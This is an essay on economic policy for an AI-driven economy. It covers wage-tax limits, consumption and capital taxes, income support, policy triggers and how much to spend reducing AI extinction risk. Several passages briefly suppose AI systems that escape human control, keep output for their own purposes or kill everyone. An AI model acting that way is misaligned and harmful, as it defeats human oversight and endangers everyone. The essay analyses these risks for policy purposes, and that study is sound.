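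Governments have done less. The US federal government has created capital accounts for newborns, which Anthropic wants to extend to adults. Brookings (2026), another think tank, describes the many American proposals as "a soup, not a plan". It sorts them by whether they slow automation, try to steer employers, provide buffers such as benefits, or make deeper changes. Sorting proposals by purpose is useful, but a government also has to know which to start first.

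### What happens to tax revenue

All of these policies cost money, and tax revenue could shrink just when governments need more of it. Personal income and payroll taxes supply 84 percent of US federal revenue, according to *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*. Most of the revenue from those taxes comes from wages.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages could ever raise. Write s for the labor share, t for the tax rate, and ε for how strongly people's hours respond to their take-home pay:

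1. Revenue is t × s as a share of output.
2. A higher rate makes people work less, which shrinks output. With capital fixed, output is proportional to (1 − t)^(ε × s).
3. Revenue is highest when t × (1 − t)^(ε × s) is as large as possible, which happens at t = 1/(1 + ε × s).

Maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + ε × s)

If ε is 0.5, an assumption chosen here for illustration, the formula gives:

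| Labor share | Rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% of output |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

All US taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP. If the labor share fell below about 29 percent, no tax on wages could raise that much, however high the rate.

In the extreme scenario for 2030, labor's share of output falls but total wages hardly change, so an unchanged wage tax would bring in about as much money as it would have without AI. The government's difficulty would be paying for new needs, such as the transfer of 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers.

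### Which taxes suit which stage

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, labor loses its importance but people are still the consumers. In the second, AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes.

| | Main tax | Supporting tax |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Wages | Consumption, capital income |
| Stage 1 | Consumption | Capital income |
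| Stage 2 | Capital that AI systems own | |

A consumption tax suits the first stage because people pay it wherever their money comes from. If the sales tax is 25 percent, someone with $125,000 can buy $100,000 of goods, whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. A constant consumption tax of 25 percent is therefore equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. It also takes the same fraction whether people spend their money this year or in 2050, so it gives them no reason to save less.

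A tax on capital income takes a larger share of what savers accumulate when returns are higher. If savings earn 5 percent a year, a 40 percent tax on that income reduces what a saver can spend after ten years by about 17 percent. If AI raises the return to 30 percent, the same tax reduces it by 62 percent. The tax would also discourage investment during the years when, as in the extreme scenario, the supply of capital determines whether the average wage rises or falls.

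Korinek and Lockwood prove that replacing a tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax can make everyone better off. The normal return is what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. The proof assumes, among other things, that people can borrow freely and that their productivity doesn't change over their lives. Without those assumptions, some people could lose. If evasion limits the consumption tax, a moderate tax on capital becomes useful, and some leading tax economists already favor one.

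The argument doesn't apply to profits above the normal return, which economists call rents. The owner of a radio frequency or a plot of land can't make less of it in response to a tax. Monopoly profits from AI could also be taxed, but they are hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion, nine fail, and the tenth ends up worth $12 billion. Its profit of $11 billion looks like a rent, but investors as a group made only $2 billion. If they had expected a tax to take most of the winner's profit, they might not have invested.

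The same reasoning applies to popular ideas for taxing AI. A tax on AI services that households buy is a consumption tax, so it suits the first stage. A tax on compute or robots that businesses use is a tax on capital, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave it for the second. This advice is convenient for AI companies, and Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the advice follows from results that economists derived in the 1970s.

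One argument for taxing robots early is that the tax could push inventors toward tools that help workers instead of replacing them, as Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have shown. This works only while labor is still worth helping, so the tax would lose its purpose as AI approached AGI.

Consumption taxes also have a limit, because in the second stage human consumption could become too small a share of output to fund a government. To raise 25 percent of GDP, the tax rate has to be 37.5 percent when people consume about two thirds of output. It would have to be 62.5 percent if investment took 60 percent of output and people consumed the other 40.

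Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI's capital at that point to harvesting a growing tree. In their example, the capital would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax. Taking 4 percent of it each year would reduce that growth to about 15 percent, and taking 10 percent would reduce it to 8 percent. People get more from the higher tax for the first 14 years and less after that, so the best rate depends on how patient they are.

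In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. The best rate is about 11 percent in a version that Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, where extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. So the headline figure of 4 percent is probably too low, even if the rest of the model is right.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let anyone tax them. The model can't be used to answer this, because it assumes that the government can collect taxes. Weinzierl is also less worried about the first stage, because most rich countries already have large consumption taxes, and taxing capital owners may be worth some lost efficiency if it makes people accept the system as legitimate. Weinzierl thinks the question of what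 to do for people who lose their work is more urgent.

### Retraining, wage insurance, income support and ownership

Different policies help displaced workers at different levels of AI capability:

| | AI does some desk work | AI does nearly all desk work | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps if linked to vacancies | Helps people move into physical work | Mostly stops working |
| Wage insurance | Helps | Helps, but gets expensive | Mostly stops working |
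| Income support | Helps | Helps if it also covers new entrants | Works if taxes no longer depend on wages |
| Capital ownership | Too small to matter much | Helps those who started early | Essential |

Retraining helps only if there is a job for the worker afterward. Evidence on traditional government programs is mixed, but short courses designed with particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly. In the extreme scenario, physical work pays a third more than it would without AI, so training an accountant as an electrician could be worth a lot. With AGI, a machine could do the electrician's job too, so retraining would make sense only for work that customers want a person to do.

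It is also hard to know what to train people for. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite effects on their pay and employment. When a machine takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise. A list of occupations "exposed to AI" doesn't show which parts of each job AI will take over.

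Wage insurance temporarily tops up the pay of people who take a worse job after losing a better one. If someone goes from $80,000 a year to $50,000, for example, the government might pay half the difference, $15,000 a year, for two years. An American study found such a program paid for itself, because people went back to work sooner, claimed less in benefits and paid more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The policy is designed for workers who can find a new job and whose pay will eventually recover. If wages fall permanently, the top-up either ends too soon or becomes a permanent pension based on a job that no longer exists.

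Income support can help people even if there are no new jobs for them. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors improving unemployment insurance over inventing a new scheme, because unemployment insurance already operates in all 50 states. That is sensible for the next few years. Longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to stop people from looking for work, according to research that Anthropic cites. But unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover people who have never had a job, and the early harm may fall on them. BIEN's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026), from a network that promotes basic income, cites tentative evidence that fewer workers aged 22 to 25 are entering the most exposed occupations.

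A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would reach them, but it would be expensive while AI is only moderately productive. Paying every American $12,000 a year would cost about 14 percent of today's GDP. If output per person tripled, the same payments would cost less than 5 percent of GDP. The policy becomes affordable at about the level of AI capability that makes it necessary, though perhaps not in the same year.

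*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes policies that don't require the government to predict whether jobs will stay scarce. Workers displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. Everyone would also get a small cash payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The payment would do little by itself, but it would give the government a working way to pay everyone. If jobs stayed scarce, the government could then raise the amount with one vote, without first taking the time to build a payment system.

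Weinzierl doubts that a large basic income would be enough for a healthy society and would rather subsidize work, including meaningful activities that nobody pays for today. Korinek and Lockwood cite research finding that payments should depend on working only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as structure and social contact. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large those overlooked benefits are. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a short shock could make a permanent change worse by tying incomes more closely to jobs that are disappearing.

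Broader ownership takes the longest to build. At a 5 percent return, replacing a $40,000 wage takes $800,000 of capital, and an account that starts with $5,000 grows to only about $8,100 in ten years. If AI raised the return to 30 percent, the account would grow to about $69,000 over the same period and then earn more than $20,000 a year. Korinek and Lockwood therefore regard public investment funds and individual accounts, which pay the most in futures where wages matter least, as insurance against uncertainty about AI's timing and power.

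The insurance is imperfect. Share prices already reflect some of the expected gains from AI, so a fund that held only AI companies could lose much of its value if progress stalled. A broader fund would be safer but might miss the companies that gained the most. No fund could help much if mass displacement came within two or three years.

### Design a trigger

A trigger is a rule that starts a policy when an indicator passes a set level, so lawmakers can agree on a response before they agree on a forecast. For example, *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* proposes an index of job disruption that would activate a tax on corporate equity only in a crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. The plan would cost almost nothing if AI stalled. But investors who saw the index rising might sell shares or move companies abroad before the tax began.

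Every indicator involves a trade-off between speed and relevance. The lags below are approximate.

| Indicator | Lag | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's success rate on work tasks | Days or weeks after a model's release | Firms may not use what AI can do |
| Share of work done with AI | Months | It doesn't show whether workers lose |
| Unemployment in exposed occupations | One to several months | Samples are small, and it misses people never hired |
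| Overall unemployment | About a month | It rises in any recession and misses pay cuts |
| Labor share | A quarter or more, plus revisions | It also moves for reasons unrelated to AI |

The publication lag is only part of the delay. Suppose layoffs begin in January and unemployment crosses the threshold in July. If the rule requires a three-month average above the threshold, the condition is met in September, and the figures come out in October. If states then need two months to change their software, the first payments go out in December, 11 months after the layoffs began. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. Most of those losses could therefore occur before the first payments.

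The United States already faces this problem with a program that, since 1970, has extended unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Its triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well.

A trigger based only on unemployment could also never activate. The extreme scenario would activate Anthropic's second tier by 2030, but not if wages adjusted immediately, because cognitive workers would then have low pay instead of losing their jobs. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, underemployment, labor force participation and the labor share, but doesn't give thresholds for them.

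Triggers can also give false alarms. An unemployment trigger could have fired when the US rate reached 10 percent in 2009 or almost 15 percent in 2020, though AI caused neither rise. The labor share fell below 60 percent before 2019, so a trigger at that level would have fired before ChatGPT existed. A trigger based on AI's test scores might have fired after the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores in September 2026, even though solving those games displaced no workers.

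The harm from a false alarm depends on the policy it triggers. Longer unemployment benefits triggered by a pandemic still go to people who need them, but a tax on compute or a limit on automation that starts by mistake can do lasting damage. Help that is easy to reverse should therefore have a sensitive trigger, perhaps any one of several indicators. A policy that is hard to reverse should require several indicators at once, including one that shows AI is doing the work people have lost. Success rates on tasks are better suited to triggering preparations than payments, because they change before the other indicators do.

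### How much to spend on preventing extinction

Being unprepared for some risks could kill everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) applies the method that governments use for road safety to this problem. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

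The main calculation makes these assumptions:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations don't count.

In the model, it is best for society to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the most uncertain assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations, but it was zero in a third of them.

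These figures may be wrong, because the model seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about $88,000 per person, even if a year's income is only the $56,000 that the average American consumes. According to Jones, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

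The last two columns of this table count the cost in every year and leave the rest of the model unchanged:

| Years until the danger | Jones's result, 1% risk | Corrected, 1% risk | Corrected, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP a year | 0% | 17% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 0% | 8% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 0% | 1.5% |

When the danger is ten years away, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was higher, at 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. Alternatively, if people value one future generation as Jones suggests, the corrected spending figure for a 1 percent risk is nearly 3 percent of GDP a year. Either assumption supports Jones's more cautious conclusion that spending 1 percent of GDP or more a year can be justified, at least for a danger ten years away.

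After the correction, timing matters much more. A distant danger justifies less spending per year, partly because the spending can be spread over more years and partly because today's adults will have fewer years left to lose. The second is a strange reason to neglect a risk to everyone, and counting future generations would remove much of its effect.

The effectiveness of the spending is even less certain than the risk. Nobody knows what fraction of the danger a year's GDP would remove, and Lashkari's (2023) *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* emphasizes the huge uncertainty about the model's parameters. Eight percent of US GDP is also more than $2 trillion a year, far more than safety research could use well at first, and it takes years to train researchers. If the danger might come in five years, the money that expands the field has to be spent first.
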